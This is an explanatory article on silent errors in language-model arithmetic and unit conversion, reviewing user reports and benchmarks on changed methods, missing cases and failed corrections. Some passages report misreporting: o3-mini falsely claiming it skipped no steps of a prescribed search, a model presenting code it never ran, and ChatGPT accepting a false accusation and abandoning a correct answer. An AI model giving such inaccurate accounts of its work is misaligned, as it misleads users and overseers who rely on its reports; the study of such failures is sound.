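# Silent errors in multi-step arithmetic by language models: changed methods, missing cases and failed corrections

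## What is a silent error in a calculation?

A *silent error* is a wrong result that a language model delivers with no warning, error message or visible break in the work. A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. People ask them to total invoices, convert units and fill in tables, where a wrong figure can look just like a right one. In a long calculation, a silent error can arise when the model changes its formula or conversion factor partway through, or leaves an item in the input out of the answer. The error can remain even after someone asks the model to check the result.

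The term has a precise use in research on small models that turn a customer's order into structured data. Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, gave two such models 1,357 pizza orders written by people and sorted every output into one of four outcomes, whose shares add up to one:

correct + silent + unparseable + refused = 1

Software can reject an output it cannot parse (read as an order) and ask the customer again. A silent error parses but describes the wrong order. Counting the two kinds of failure separately matters because a tidy format can hide errors. When the larger model wrote its orders in JSON, a standard notation for structured data, only 0.3% of outputs failed to parse, but 14.9% were silently wrong. When it wrote them in plain words, 4.6% failed to parse and 4.5% were silently wrong. *Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders* (2026), by the same researchers,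 shows a valid ticket that is missing the customer's coke.

The definition also applies to arithmetic, which probably offers less protection against silent errors than the pizza example does. Any string of digits is a well-formed number, so 49.95 passes a format check as easily as 50.35.

### How a model produces a number

A model reads and writes in *tokens*, chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a few digits. It builds an answer one token at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of everything before it. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) describes two common ways of splitting numbers into tokens. The Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open-source GPT models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. The number 111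 is three tokens in the first kind of model and one in the second. For many commercial models, the method isn't known outside the company, and *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) leaves models without public documentation unclassified.

A token has no built-in numerical value. The model has to learn from its training text that 154 is one more than 153, and Dutulescu and colleagues point out that many numbers appear too rarely in that text for the model to learn much about them. Splitting numbers into tokens can also obscure place value, the rule that a digit's position determines its value. The survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as a persistent bottleneck.

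A model asked to convert 111 pounds to kilograms can write the result at once or write some working first, called its *chain of thought*. Developers train a *reasoning model* to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the report found that such systems have improved at mathematics, coding and science. But *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models needed excessive amounts of reasoning text to solve even basic calculations. The working also consists of tokens, and the model writes a line such as "111 × 0.45 = 49.95" in the same way as it writes a sentence, even though the line looks like a calculator's output.

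To get an actual calculator involved, the model has to make a *tool call*, a request to run outside software. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, sets out the sequence:

1. An application sends the model a question together with a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with a call, for example "multiply 111 by 0.45359237".
3. The application runs the code.
4. The application sends the output back to the model.
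5. The model writes its final answer or makes another call.

Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* states that the model never runs the function itself. With OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a tool of this kind, the model writes a Python program and receives its printed output.

When a model uses a tool call for the multiplication, it still has to choose the factor, copy in the weights and copy out the results. If the model writes 0.45 into its program as the factor, Python will return 49.95 without raising an error.

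### Unit conversion, and an error of 18 orders of magnitude

Most unit conversions are a single multiplication by a fixed number, the *conversion factor*. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of 36 feet. A foot is 0.3048 metres, so 36 × 0.3048 = 10.9728 metres. Dividing by the same factor converts metres back to feet. A few conversions work differently (to convert miles per gallon to litres per 100 kilometres, one divides 235.215 by the miles per gallon), but conversions of weight and length need only the factor, which is the same for every quantity. The factor that converts 40 pounds to kilograms must also convert 150 pounds, so a table that uses two different factors for the same pair of units contains an error or at least needs an explanation.

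Harder conversions chain several factors together. Take the speed of light in furlongs per fortnight. Light travels 299,792,458 metres in a second. Under the *Weights and Measures Act 1985* (1985), a British statute, a furlong is 220 yards and a yard is 0.9144 metres, which makes a furlong 201.168 metres. A fortnight is 14 days, or 1,209,600 seconds. So the answer is

299,792,458 × 1,209,600 ÷ 201.168 ≈ 1.8 × 10^12 furlongs per fortnight.

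A user of OpenAI's developer forum who signs as Mike put this question to ChatGPT and reported that its answer was wrong by 18 orders of magnitude, a factor of a billion billion. His correct value agrees with the calculation above. This is weak evidence about models because it is one person's report and he does not name the model. The thread is also old. Its last activity was in February 2024, according to a list under Mark_smith's *1:80quadrillion?* (2025), a later post on the forum. Mike does not mention any warning from the chatbot, though, so the case illustrates that an error can be silent, meaning unflagged, even when it is very large. Hardly anyone has a feel for how many furlongs light covers in a fortnight, so a reader without a second source could accept almost any figure.

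An error of about 0.2% can change a decision. Goldsmith (2026), in *Let's Call It ~0-SUM Engineering*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes asking a model whether a pallet of 454 kg belonged in a freight tier that starts at 1,000 pounds. The model used 2.20462 pounds per kilogram, got 1,000.9 pounds and chose the right tier. The everyday factor of 2.2 would have given 998.8 pounds and the wrong tier. Goldsmith imagined this second case rather than observing it, but his arithmetic is right.

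### A constructed example

No model produced the following exchange. It puts together behaviours that published cases show separately.

A user gives a model seven weights, asks for each in kilograms, and wants every weight above 50 kg flagged. Six are in pounds, and item F is in stones and pounds, which people in Britain often use for their own weight. The *Weights and Measures Act 1985* defines a pound as exactly 0.45359237 kilograms and a stone as 14 pounds.

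| Item | Weight given | Factor the model used | Model's answer (kg) | Correct answer (kg) | Truly above 50 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 lb | 0.45359 | 18.14 | 18.14 | no |
| B | 75 lb | 0.45359 | 34.02 | 34.02 | no |
| C | 96 lb | 0.45359 | 43.54 | 43.54 | no |
| D | 111 lb | 0.45 | 49.95 | 50.35 | yes |
| E | 130 lb | 0.45 | 58.50 | 58.97 | yes |
| F | 9 stone 6 lb | none | missing | 59.87 | yes |
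| G | 150 lb | 0.45 | 67.50 | 68.04 | yes |

Suppose the user sees only the item letters and the model's answers, followed by a line stating that two weights, E and G, are above 50 kg. Four weights are actually above 50 kg.

Two separate faults produce the wrong count. In one, the model starts multiplying by 0.45 after item C, which is about 0.8% too low. This makes the results for E and G roughly half a kilogram too low, but both stay on the correct side of the 50 kg limit. Item D, at 111 pounds, gets the wrong label. The limit equals 110.23 pounds with the exact factor but 111.11 pounds with 0.45, so any weight between those two figures is mislabeled.

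Item F, which needs an extra step before the multiplication (9 × 14 + 6 = 132 pounds), never appears in the output. Restoring the right factor would raise the count to three, and reaching four would also require including F.

The user asks the model to recheck D. The model multiplies 111 by 0.45 again, gets 49.95 and confirms its answer. The multiplication is correct, but the recheck could not have found the error because it reused the wrong factor. An *independent check* is a test whose inputs and method do not come from the answer being tested, such as looking up the factor in an official table.

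### Method drift, dropped cases and failure to revise

Between C and D, the model shows *method drift*, which is an unmentioned change of formula, conversion factor, rounding or rule during one task. A change that the model announces does not count. If it had written "from here on I use 0.45 as an approximation", the table would still have been questionable, but the user would have had a fair chance of questioning it. Variation between runs does not count either, as with Goldsmith's imagined pallet, which gets different factors on two separate calls.

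A calculation can contain drift or an error without the other. If a model used 0.45 for the whole table, it would not drift, but it would still put D on the wrong side of the limit. Switching from 0.45359 to 0.453592 halfway down would be drift, strictly speaking, but every figure in this table would still be right to two decimals.

Item F is a *dropped case*, which is an input item or a valid solution that is missing from the output without notice. For example, the equation x² = 9 has the solutions 3 and −3, so if an answer gives only 3, then −3 is a dropped case. The coke missing from the ticket is also a dropped case. If the output had included the note "F left out, mixed units", F would still be missing from the table, but the user would know.

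*Failure to revise* means keeping or repeating a flawed method after being told of the error, whether or not the model agrees that it erred. A model that apologizes and then multiplies by 0.45 again has still failed to revise. The recheck of D is a borderline case because the user pointed at the figure without saying what was wrong with it. It would be a clear case if the user had said that D should be 50.35 and the model had still answered 49.95. The opposite is *self-correction*, in which a model finds and repairs its own error, with or without feedback.

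People often say that a model "refuses" to correct itself, usually meaning that it answers a disputed calculation by repeating the same method. The word is misleading, because elsewhere in the field a refusal is a model declining to answer. For example, the ordering model of Ahmed and colleagues prints a question mark in reply to something off the menu, and they count this refusal as a visible outcome.

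### Neighbouring problems

Rounding is not an error when the person doing it declares it and keeps enough digits for the purpose. In its example, NIST rounds 10.9728 metres to 11.0 because "36 feet" has only two significant digits, and the longer figure would imply more precision than the measurement had. NIST's table of factors gives the pound as 0.4535924 kilograms, one digit short of the exact value, and marks exact factors in bold to distinguish them from rounded ones. Over 150 pounds, the missing digit changes the result by a few milligrams. The rounding to 0.45 in the constructed example is an error because the answer doesn't disclose it and it is too coarse for a limit of 50 kg.

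A silent error doesn't stop the program or produce an error message, as a crash does. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that most broken tool calls return an error or time out. But 11 of the 15 public research services tested there answered at least one plausible mistake in a request with a response that looked successful. Some ignored a misnamed filter. Others cut a page of results short, so the model can be missing cases before it starts calculating.

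The model itself can also hide an error. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 incidents in one working system, calls a system "fail-plausible" if it turns an internal error into coherent but false output. In four of the incidents, material such as error logs or stale alerts had leaked into the model's input, and the model produced confident fabrications from it.

The term "silent error" describes a model's output and makes no claim about how or why the model produced it. To deceive deliberately, the model would need to have the right value available in some form and give a different one in order to mislead. Goldsmith, writing about a wrong invoice total, comments that the model neither lied nor computed. That is a fair reading of an isolated sum, though the sum alone cannot prove it.

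Method drift happens within one task, with the same model throughout. It differs from a change in answers from one month to the next, which can happen because a company has replaced the model or altered the software that runs it. Engineers also use the term "silent errors" for faults in that software. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 such issues, in which the text may look valid while benchmark scores fall, or identical inputs give different results under different configurations. Around 19% of them were caused by numerical precision in the machine's arithmetic, with no mistake in the program's logic. Such a fault could well put a wrong number in someone's table, but whoever operates the software has to fix it.

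## What do the recorded cases show?

No known published transcript shows method drift, a dropped case and failure to revise together in one unit conversion. Most of the recorded cases come from blog posts by individual users, and some come from small tests. The tasks range from song lengths to steel poles. Several cases show none of the three behaviours, only a wrong sum that looked correct.

### Wrong sums in tidy answers

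Jaiswal (2025), in *You still need to verify your LLM calculator results*, describes asking the free version of OpenAI's GPT-5 to add up the lengths of the twelve songs on a Taylor Swift album. GPT-5 separated the minutes from the seconds, which is a sensible method, and wrote out both sums. The seconds came to 340, or 5 minutes 40 seconds, and that was correct. The minutes looked like this:

3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 38

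The sum is actually 36. GPT-5 therefore gave the album's length as 43:40, although the listed times add up to 41:40.

After Jaiswal replied "cool", GPT-5 offered an average. It divided 2,620 seconds by 12 and got about 3:38 per song. The division is right, but the true total is 2,500 seconds, which gives an average of about 3:28. GPT-5 had reused its own earlier total, which was two minutes too long, without going back to the song lengths.

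The error came to light by accident, when a post on Twitter gave the album's length as 41 minutes. Jaiswal first suspected Gemini, the Google model that had extracted the track list from an image. Gemini had in fact left out the title of the first song. GPT-5 then matched the remaining eleven titles with the wrong lengths and labelled the twelfth length "(final track)", without mentioning that a title was missing. These mistakes didn't affect the sum. Nobody challenged GPT-5 about the total, so we don't know how it would have responded.

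xAI's Grok 3 made a similar slip in a table in 2025, when a developer asked it to list countries by GDP per capita in yen. Grok found the figures in dollars and multiplied them by a rate it chose, 146 yen to the dollar. For Luxembourg, it gave 140,941 × 146 as 20,577,186. The correct product is 20,577,386, so Grok's figure was 200 yen too low, an error of about 0.001%.

The developer caught the mistake with a calculator, but the figure he published as correct, 21,891,386, is also wrong. It is the product of 149,941 and 146, so he probably mistyped a digit. Anyone who trusted his figure would think Grok had been off by 6%. He also reported that Grok got 3 of 32 conversions wrong in one mode, none of 13 in another and all 11 in a third. Those counts need recomputing before anyone relies on them. Grok used a different exchange rate in each mode, but this is not method drift because the modes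 were separate runs.

In April 2026, Goldsmith tested an unnamed model on a longer sum, asking it to total a 25-line invoice. The model answered $9,094.31, but the correct total was $9,194.33. The $100.02 difference might come from a wrong digit, a misread line or errors spread across several lines, but the total alone doesn't show which. Goldsmith argues in his newsletter that language models shouldn't do arithmetic at all. He doesn't publish the invoice, so nobody else can repeat the test.

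A model with access to a calculator can still make errors in the text it writes about the results. In KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, a model called Luna ran its database queries correctly, then described one region's total as "more than 60% above" that of two others combined. The totals were 3,675.49 and 3,575.70, a gap of 2.8%. Another comparison in the same paragraph was correct. In two other runs, the model presented code that it had never executed.

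### Missing solutions and missing states

The best-documented dropped case is in a digit puzzle. In Computational Complexity's *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch looks for digits A, B, C, D and E such that

ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320

Here ABCDE means the five-digit number with those digits. A can't be zero, and different letters may stand for the same digit. Gasarch solved the puzzle by hand and found seven solutions. In case he had missed any, he then asked ChatGPT for all the solutions and a proof that there were no others. ChatGPT found five and said the list was complete.

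Its working makes it possible to locate the omission exactly. ChatGPT wrote each number out by place value, added the terms and divided by 5:

2000A + 400B + 60C + 8D + E = 4064

This leaves only 1 and 2 as values for A. If A is 2, the other terms must add up to 64, so B is 0. With C = 1, the only solution is D = 0 and E = 4. With C = 0, the equation becomes 8D + E = 64. ChatGPT found D = 8 and E = 0 but missed D = 7 and E = 8 (56 + 8 = 64).

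If A is 1 and B is 5, the remaining terms must again add up to 64. This is the same subproblem as before, and ChatGPT reused its incomplete result. Because it had overlooked one pair of digits, it missed two solutions, (2,0,0,7,8) and (1,5,0,7,8).

Before finishing, ChatGPT substituted each of its five solutions into the original equation, and all five were correct. This made the answer look more reliable but didn't test the claim that the list was complete, because substitution can't reveal missing solutions.

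ChatGPT also changed a figure in its working without saying so. It needed the maximum of 400B + 60C + 8D + E and first gave 4621, having taken 400 × 9 to be 4000. A page later it gave the correct maximum, 4221. This is method drift only in a loose sense, since the model corrected a figure and the answer did not depend on either value.

Gasarch then told ChatGPT that it had left out (1,5,0,7,8) and (2,0,0,8,0). He didn't mention (2,0,0,7,8) because he wanted to see whether ChatGPT would find it. ChatGPT apologized, ran a program that tried every combination, and listed all seven solutions, including the one he had withheld.

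But (2,0,0,8,0) had been in its original list. ChatGPT accepted the false accusation along with the true one, and then miscounted the solutions in its summary. It credited Gasarch with two, added one more, and mentioned "the other five I listed earlier", which makes eight, one too many, because it counted (2,0,0,8,0) twice. Its apology is therefore poor evidence that it had compared the complaint with its own answer. It also told Gasarch that its error rate on such tasks is essentially zero when it runs an exhaustive check, but gave no measurement to support this.

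Gasarch used the free version and guesses that it was GPT-5.1. His colleague Lance recalls hearing about the puzzle in November, about three months before the post. According to comments on Computational Complexity, GPT-5.2 Thinking solved it, and so did Lance's paid version, once with a program and once by logic. These successes may be due to a better model or to access to a programming tool. Another commenter notes that the puzzle had circulated on LinkedIn in the meantime, so a worked solution may have been online by then. People can miss cases too, and one reader reported overlooking the solutions that end in zero.

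Missing items are easier to notice when the reader knows how many there should be. In *ChatGPT in Shambles*, Marcus describes asking the free version of ChatGPT, in early 2025, for a table of income and population in the United States. More than half the states were missing. He was reading on his phone and didn't notice until he had asked for another column and began to wonder where Florida was. ChatGPT apologized and produced a much longer list, but it left out Alaska, which the short table had included. After another query, ChatGPT put Alaska back.

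In the same conversation, Marcus asked how many vowels are in the names of the Canadian provinces. ChatGPT said British Columbia has nine (it has six) and counted the h in Northwest Territories as a vowel. It took three tries to get British Columbia right. Of the recorded conversations, this one probably comes closest to containing all three behaviours. ChatGPT left out states, made corrections that failed, and may have changed its rule for what counts as a vowel from one row to another. But these behaviours appeared in separate tasks, none of which was a unit conversion.

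### Mixed units and changing values

The cases closest to the constructed example are old. In June 2023, the engineer behind Leancrew's *ChatGPT and beam bending* asked ChatGPT how far a steel beam would sag in the middle under an evenly spread load. The beam was 24 feet long and carried 2,000 pounds per foot. ChatGPT chose the correct formula:

δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI)

In this formula δ is the sag, w the load per unit of length and L the length. E is the stiffness of the steel, and I is the *moment of inertia*, a measure of how well the shape of the beam's cross-section resists bending. ChatGPT entered the length in feet, though E and I were in inches, and the load in pounds, though E was in thousands of pounds. It also made an arithmetic error, answering 1.79 inches when its inputs give 2.98. With consistent units the sag is 5.15 inches.

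The formula was right and the answer had a plausible size, so someone without engineering knowledge would have had little reason to doubt it. ChatGPT mixed its units from the start rather than switching partway, so this isn't method drift.

A clearer candidate for drift dates from the same spring. Kiers (2026), in *A Forensic Analysis of LLM Math Errors*, goes back over four conversations with ChatGPT from March to May 2023. He had used them to plan an obstacle course for his son's birthday, and its steel poles bent almost immediately. For what he describes as the same 1.5-inch pipe, ChatGPT had given four different moments of inertia, from 0.00378 to 0.543 inches to the fourth power. The standard formula uses the pipe's outer and inner diameters:

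I = π/64 × (1.9⁴ − 1.61⁴) ≈ 0.31

Most of this spread is variation between conversations, but two of the values, 0.091 and 0.543, come from a single thread on 25 March. If ChatGPT didn't mention this sixfold change, it is method drift. Kiers doesn't reproduce the messages between the two values, so this classification is likely but not certain.

His chats also contain a unit error. In May, ChatGPT proposed calculating a force by multiplying a stress by an area and dividing the result by 7 feet. That gives an answer in pounds per foot, which is not a unit of force.

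Newer evidence of values going astray comes from Kanagawa (2026), in *Deterministic Compliance Failures in Large Language Models*. In 1987 Kanagawa wrote a program for tuning industrial controllers, and in 2026 he gave its rules to six models and asked them to carry the rules out by hand. The input is five percentages and the output is one correction to the controller. At each stage, the model has to do the following:

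1. Find the percentage in a table and read off its row number.
2. Find the label with the highest grade in that row, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Convert the label into a correction using another table.
4. If several labels tie, average their row numbers and round up.
5. Stop as soon as a stage produces a sufficiently confident result.

None of the cases requires arithmetic harder than taking an average. Six models each worked through four cases, and nine of the 24 runs went wrong. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all four cases right, Gemini Flash got none right, and the other four models got two or three right each.

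Some of the errors were simple misreadings. Gemini Think used row 22 instead of row 21 and answered 25 rather than 20. In one case, two labels tied at 0.9. Microsoft's Copilot Think Deeper identified both but used only one, which gave 18 instead of 15. Gemini Flash also reduced the tie to a single label, without notice. This is close to a dropped case, although the missing item was an intermediate value.

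The free version of ChatGPT chose a label whose grade was 0. In a second trial it chose the same label and stated that the grade was 1.0. Kanagawa gives two accounts. In one, ChatGPT had correctly read the grade as 0 moments earlier in the same chain of reasoning. In the other, the 0 came from the first trial and the 1.0 from the second. Only the first account could describe drift, which requires a change within one run.

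Gemini Flash also had a second trial and failed all four cases again, even though it had shown in conversation that it understood the rules. Evidently, a model can explain a method accurately and still not apply it.

Kanagawa concludes that the failures come from the architecture of language models, that better prompts and further training are unlikely to remove them, and that a model showing any one of them is unfit for automated work of this kind. These conclusions go well beyond what 24 runs can support. He wrote the specification, the reference program and the prompt himself, and checked the models' logs by hand. In the main test, each model ran each case once. A model that gets such cases right 75% of the time would pass all four about 32% of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32), so Claude's perfect score is weak evidence that it is more reliable than the three models that passed three. If Claude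 is more reliable, that counts against blaming an architecture that all six models broadly share.

The prompt may have partly caused at least one of the nine failures. In one case, Copilot Smart reached the right correction but continued past the point where it should have stopped. Its stated reason was that the output format "always asks for a ΔKi label", where ΔKi is one of the possible corrections. The prompt that Kanagawa prints does call for such a label at every step.

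Halstead and Westover gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini a short program that finds the factors of 6,340,427 by trying one divisor after another. They told it to follow the program exactly and then report whether it had skipped anything. The number is 1861 × 3407, so following the program would have required testing 1,860 divisors before finding the first factor. Instead, o3-mini made a few quick checks, concluded that the number was prime and told the user that it had skipped no steps.

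They say they picked this example because it was blatant, but that similar assurances were frequent. The prompt contained a comment implying that the number was prime. When they removed it, o3-mini still failed to find the factors, but its answers contained false claims of a complete search less often. Their figures for two related models are hard to use because the tallies in their table amount to false claims in about 82% of runs for o1 and 40% for o1-preview, while their text gives 27% and 6.7%.

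### Pushing back

Some users told the model that it was wrong, with mixed results even within a single conversation. When the engineer at Leancrew told ChatGPT in 2023 that it couldn't mix feet and inches, it used consistent units from then on but kept making arithmetic errors.

The clearest failure to revise in the record came from the engineer's next problem, a 12-foot cantilever (a beam fixed at one end and free at the other) with a 10,000-pound load at its midpoint. ChatGPT used a formula for a load at the free end. It also miscalculated again, giving a deflection of 1.619 inches when its formula and inputs give 3.43. The correct formula gives 1.07. When the engineer explained that the formula was for a load in a different place, ChatGPT apologized, then repeated the calculation with the same formula and inputs and got different numbers.

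ChatGPT told Kiers that a 2.5-inch pole could withstand 51,857 pounds. When he called this "batshit wrong", ChatGPT repeated the calculation and the answer. He had objected to the figure without saying what was wrong with the method, so this is slightly weaker evidence than the cantilever case.

Kiers later traced the figure to a mix-up between two lengths. ChatGPT should have used the distance from the centre of the pipe to its outer surface, about 1.44 inches, but it used the thickness of the pipe's wall, 0.203 inches. That error makes the pole look about seven times too strong. It can't be the whole explanation, because the moment of inertia he lists for that thread, 0.00378, is small enough to have lowered the result by much more than a factor of seven. Kiers did his review with the help of Claude, Anthropic's model, so his analysis depends partly on a language model.

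Another of Kiers's objections led ChatGPT to a worse answer. ChatGPT had estimated that a 7-foot, 1.5-inch pole would bend under a pull of about 43 pounds, and Kiers objected that this was absurdly low for steel. ChatGPT proposed a different approach and calculated 3,203 pounds, but it used a formula for columns that buckle when something presses down on them, and his poles would be pulled sideways. Kiers accepted the higher number because it felt safer. He now puts the theoretical limit at 140 to 194 pounds and considers the original 43 plausible for a pole in backyard soil with children swinging from it. The change was not method drift, since ChatGPT announced the new approach, but the announcement didn't help someone who couldn't judge which formula applied.

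Sometimes a request for an explanation is enough to dislodge a correct answer. In July 2025 the same engineer returned to the cantilever in Leancrew's *ChatGPT and beam bending redux*, this time asking only for the formula. ChatGPT gave the right one:

δ = 5PL³ / (48EI)

He asked ChatGPT how it had arrived at this formula, in which P is the load at the midpoint. ChatGPT produced a derivation that started from incorrect bending moments and so couldn't lead to the formula. When the results didn't match, it checked the algebra, found no mistake, and rejected its original answer as wrong. Its new answer had 11 in place of 5, which makes the deflection 2.2 times the correct value.

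The engineer identified the error himself, telling ChatGPT that the first answer had been correct and that the bending moments were wrong. Several exchanges later, after citing textbook tables that don't contain the formula, ChatGPT produced a derivation that was correct except for one sign.

### Who caught the errors

People discovered each of these errors because they had another source for the answer. Gasarch had already solved the puzzle. Kanagawa had a working program, Halstead and Westover knew the factors, and Marcus knew that Florida is a state. Jaiswal happened to see the album's official length. Kiers had doubted several of ChatGPT's figures, but he found out that his plan had failed when the poles bent.

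This makes the collection a biased sample. People publish failures that they noticed and found interesting, and they rarely publish correct answers, so the cases are bound to make models look worse than they are on average. But the collection can't include errors that nobody noticed, which matter most for this subject. These two biases work in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the cases which is larger. Kanagawa's test is partly an exception because he reports successes as well as failures, but it covers only one task.

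The choice of models is skewed too. Gasarch, Jaiswal and Marcus all used free versions of ChatGPT, as did Kanagawa for one of his six models. Paying customers may have had better results, as Lance did with the digit puzzle. The chats from 2023 show what failure to revise looks like in practice, but they provide little evidence about current systems. Estimating how often models make such errors requires tests with a fixed set of questions.

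The table below leaves out the invoice and Mike's speed of light in furlongs per fortnight, because neither report includes enough working to classify the error. "Not tested" means there is no known case of anyone telling the model about the error.

| Case | Model and date | Method drift | Dropped case | Failure to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel poles | ChatGPT, March to May 2023 | likely: two moments of inertia in one thread | no | yes: repeated 51,857 pounds |
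| Beams, numerical | ChatGPT, June 2023 | no: units mixed from the start | no | yes for the formula, no for the units |
| States and vowels | ChatGPT (free), early 2025 | possible: h counted as a vowel | yes: more than half the states, then Alaska | partly: several corrections failed |
| Prime factors | o3-mini, 2025 | yes: quick checks replaced the prescribed steps | no | not tested |
| Incomes in yen | Grok 3, 2025 | no: rate differed only between runs | unclear: at most 32 countries listed | not tested |
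| Beam formula | ChatGPT, July 2025 | no: the change was announced | no | no, but it abandoned a correct answer |
| Song lengths | GPT-5 (free), September 2025 | no | no | not tested |
| Digit puzzle | ChatGPT (free), probably GPT-5.1, late 2025 | slight: 4621 became 4221 | yes: two of seven solutions | no, but it accepted a false accusation |
| Controller rules | six models, 2026 | unclear: 0 became 1.0, perhaps between runs | close: one of two tied labels | unclear: Gemini Flash failed again after explaining the rules |
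| Regional totals | Luna, 2026 | no | no | not tested |

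## How often do current models get long arithmetic and unit conversions wrong?

The error rate depends on the model, the length of the calculation and whether the model can run code. In a small test in June 2026, the best models multiplied numbers of up to nine digits without a mistake. In a much larger test of open models, which anyone can download, accuracy on 95-step calculations averaged 20%.

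The small test, *LLM Mental Math*, covers the newest models. It is an informal check of 67 models, each of which multiplied seven pairs of numbers five times. The pairs range from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. An update on 15 June 2026 gave these scores:

| Model | Correct out of 35 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5.4 Mini | 30 |
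| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 10 |

A perfect score here doesn't rule out a fair number of errors. A model that gets 8% of such products wrong still has about a 5% chance of scoring 35 out of 35. Seven questions asked five times each are also less informative than 35 different ones. The last pair of numbers has digits that run in order, so its product may well appear in the training text. The update still calls the perfect scores a major improvement over May 2025.

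The larger studies all tested older models, so their rates don't carry over directly to models released since mid-2026.

### Misaligned digits and failed carries

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested the addition of two whole numbers with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They drew 100 random pairs for every length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 sums per model. They tested six models without tools, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025.

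All six models became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits, even though a reply counted as correct if any number in it matched the true sum. Some models, however, did better at certain lengths than at slightly shorter ones.

Most of the wrong answers fell into two types. In a *misalignment* error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had slipped sideways. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. If the first number slips one place to the left, the sum becomes

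5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006

The other type involves carrying. To work out 147 + 255 on paper, one starts from the right:

1. 7 + 5 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1.
2. 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which gives 402.

A model that answers at once has to write the 4 before any of the digits that determine the carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann found in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) that models rely on a shortcut that usually works for two numbers but misses a carry that passes through several columns. In this sum, the middle digits, 4 and 5, add up to only 9, so the shortcut predicts no carry and the answer starts with 3.

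Bie and colleagues call a column a *close carry* if its total, including any carry from the right, is 9 or 10. Being off by one in such a column can cause an error, which means carrying from a 9 or failing to carry from a 10.

Misalignment and close carries together account for 87.9% of the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those from GPT-5 and 92.4% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are shares of each model's errors, not error rates. Claude mostly failed at carrying, while GPT-5 and Gemini mostly misaligned the digits. A failed carry often leaves most of the digits correct, but misalignment can make nearly all of them wrong.

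Misalignment errors match the way each model splits numbers into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, whose tokens hold up to three digits, most often misplaced a number by three positions. The Gemini and Gemma models use one token per digit and usually misplaced it by one. GPT-5 splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, and it was more accurate on numbers whose length is a multiple of three, which leave no short token at the end. The models with one-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so using one token per digit doesn't fix the problem.

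Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code. It usually wrote a short Python program, and its accuracy didn't decline in the same way. The remaining errors came from sums where it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

### The chance of getting every carry right

Suppose a model fails at each close carry with probability p, and a failure at one has no effect on the others. A sum with n close carries then comes out right with probability

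(1 − p)^n

About one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum contains about 15 of them. If p, the chance that the model gets a close carry wrong, is 1%, the model gets all 15 right about 86% of the time.

Bie and colleagues used sums with exactly 15 close carries to test whether a model's failures at these carries are independent. They counted how many each model got right before its first failure. If a model fails independently at each close carry with probability p, the chance of exactly i successes followed by a failure is p(1 − p)^i. Gemma 3 27B matched this pattern well, but several other models failed less often at the last close carry than the formula predicts. The test included only correct answers and carrying errors, so it leaves out misalignment, which is the more common problem for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

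Few people add 75-digit numbers. An invoice like Goldsmith's has many short numbers, and these rates don't cover adding those. That task is probably harder per digit, because models have trouble adding more than two numbers, which Baeumel and colleagues attribute to the need to look ahead.

### Procedures of up to 95 steps

Calculations with many steps can fail in more ways than a single sum can. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models 55,000 problems to solve without tools. The models range from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each problem gives two starting numbers and a list of steps such as "S5 = S4 / S2", and the model must carry out every step and return the last value.

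On average, the first answer was correct for 63% of the 5-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step ones. Accuracy was also about 24 points lower when a step could use values from up to seven steps back than when it could use only the preceding value. A table of unit conversions is easier in this respect, since no row depends on the row above. But every row depends on the conversion factor, which may be far back in the text by the time the model reaches row 40.

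Panda and colleagues describe several things that happen in the failed outputs:

- **Missing answers.** The output contains no final answer in the required format.
- **Premature answers.** The model answers before doing the work. In one example, where the correct result was 8, Mistral 7B opened with 12, then wrote out every step correctly, reached 8 and gave 12 again.
- **Later corrections.** The model gives a wrong answer first and the right one afterwards. This was rare. Accepting any correct answer, rather than only the first, raised accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points.
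- **Under-executed traces.** The written working has fewer steps than the procedure. For one Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the share of outputs with the right number of steps fell by 54 points between 5 and 95 steps.

Between 5 and 95 steps, the share of correct answers fell by about 43 points. The share of missing answers, which are visible failures rather than silent errors, rose by about 25 points, and the share of answers that looked complete but were wrong rose by the remaining 18.

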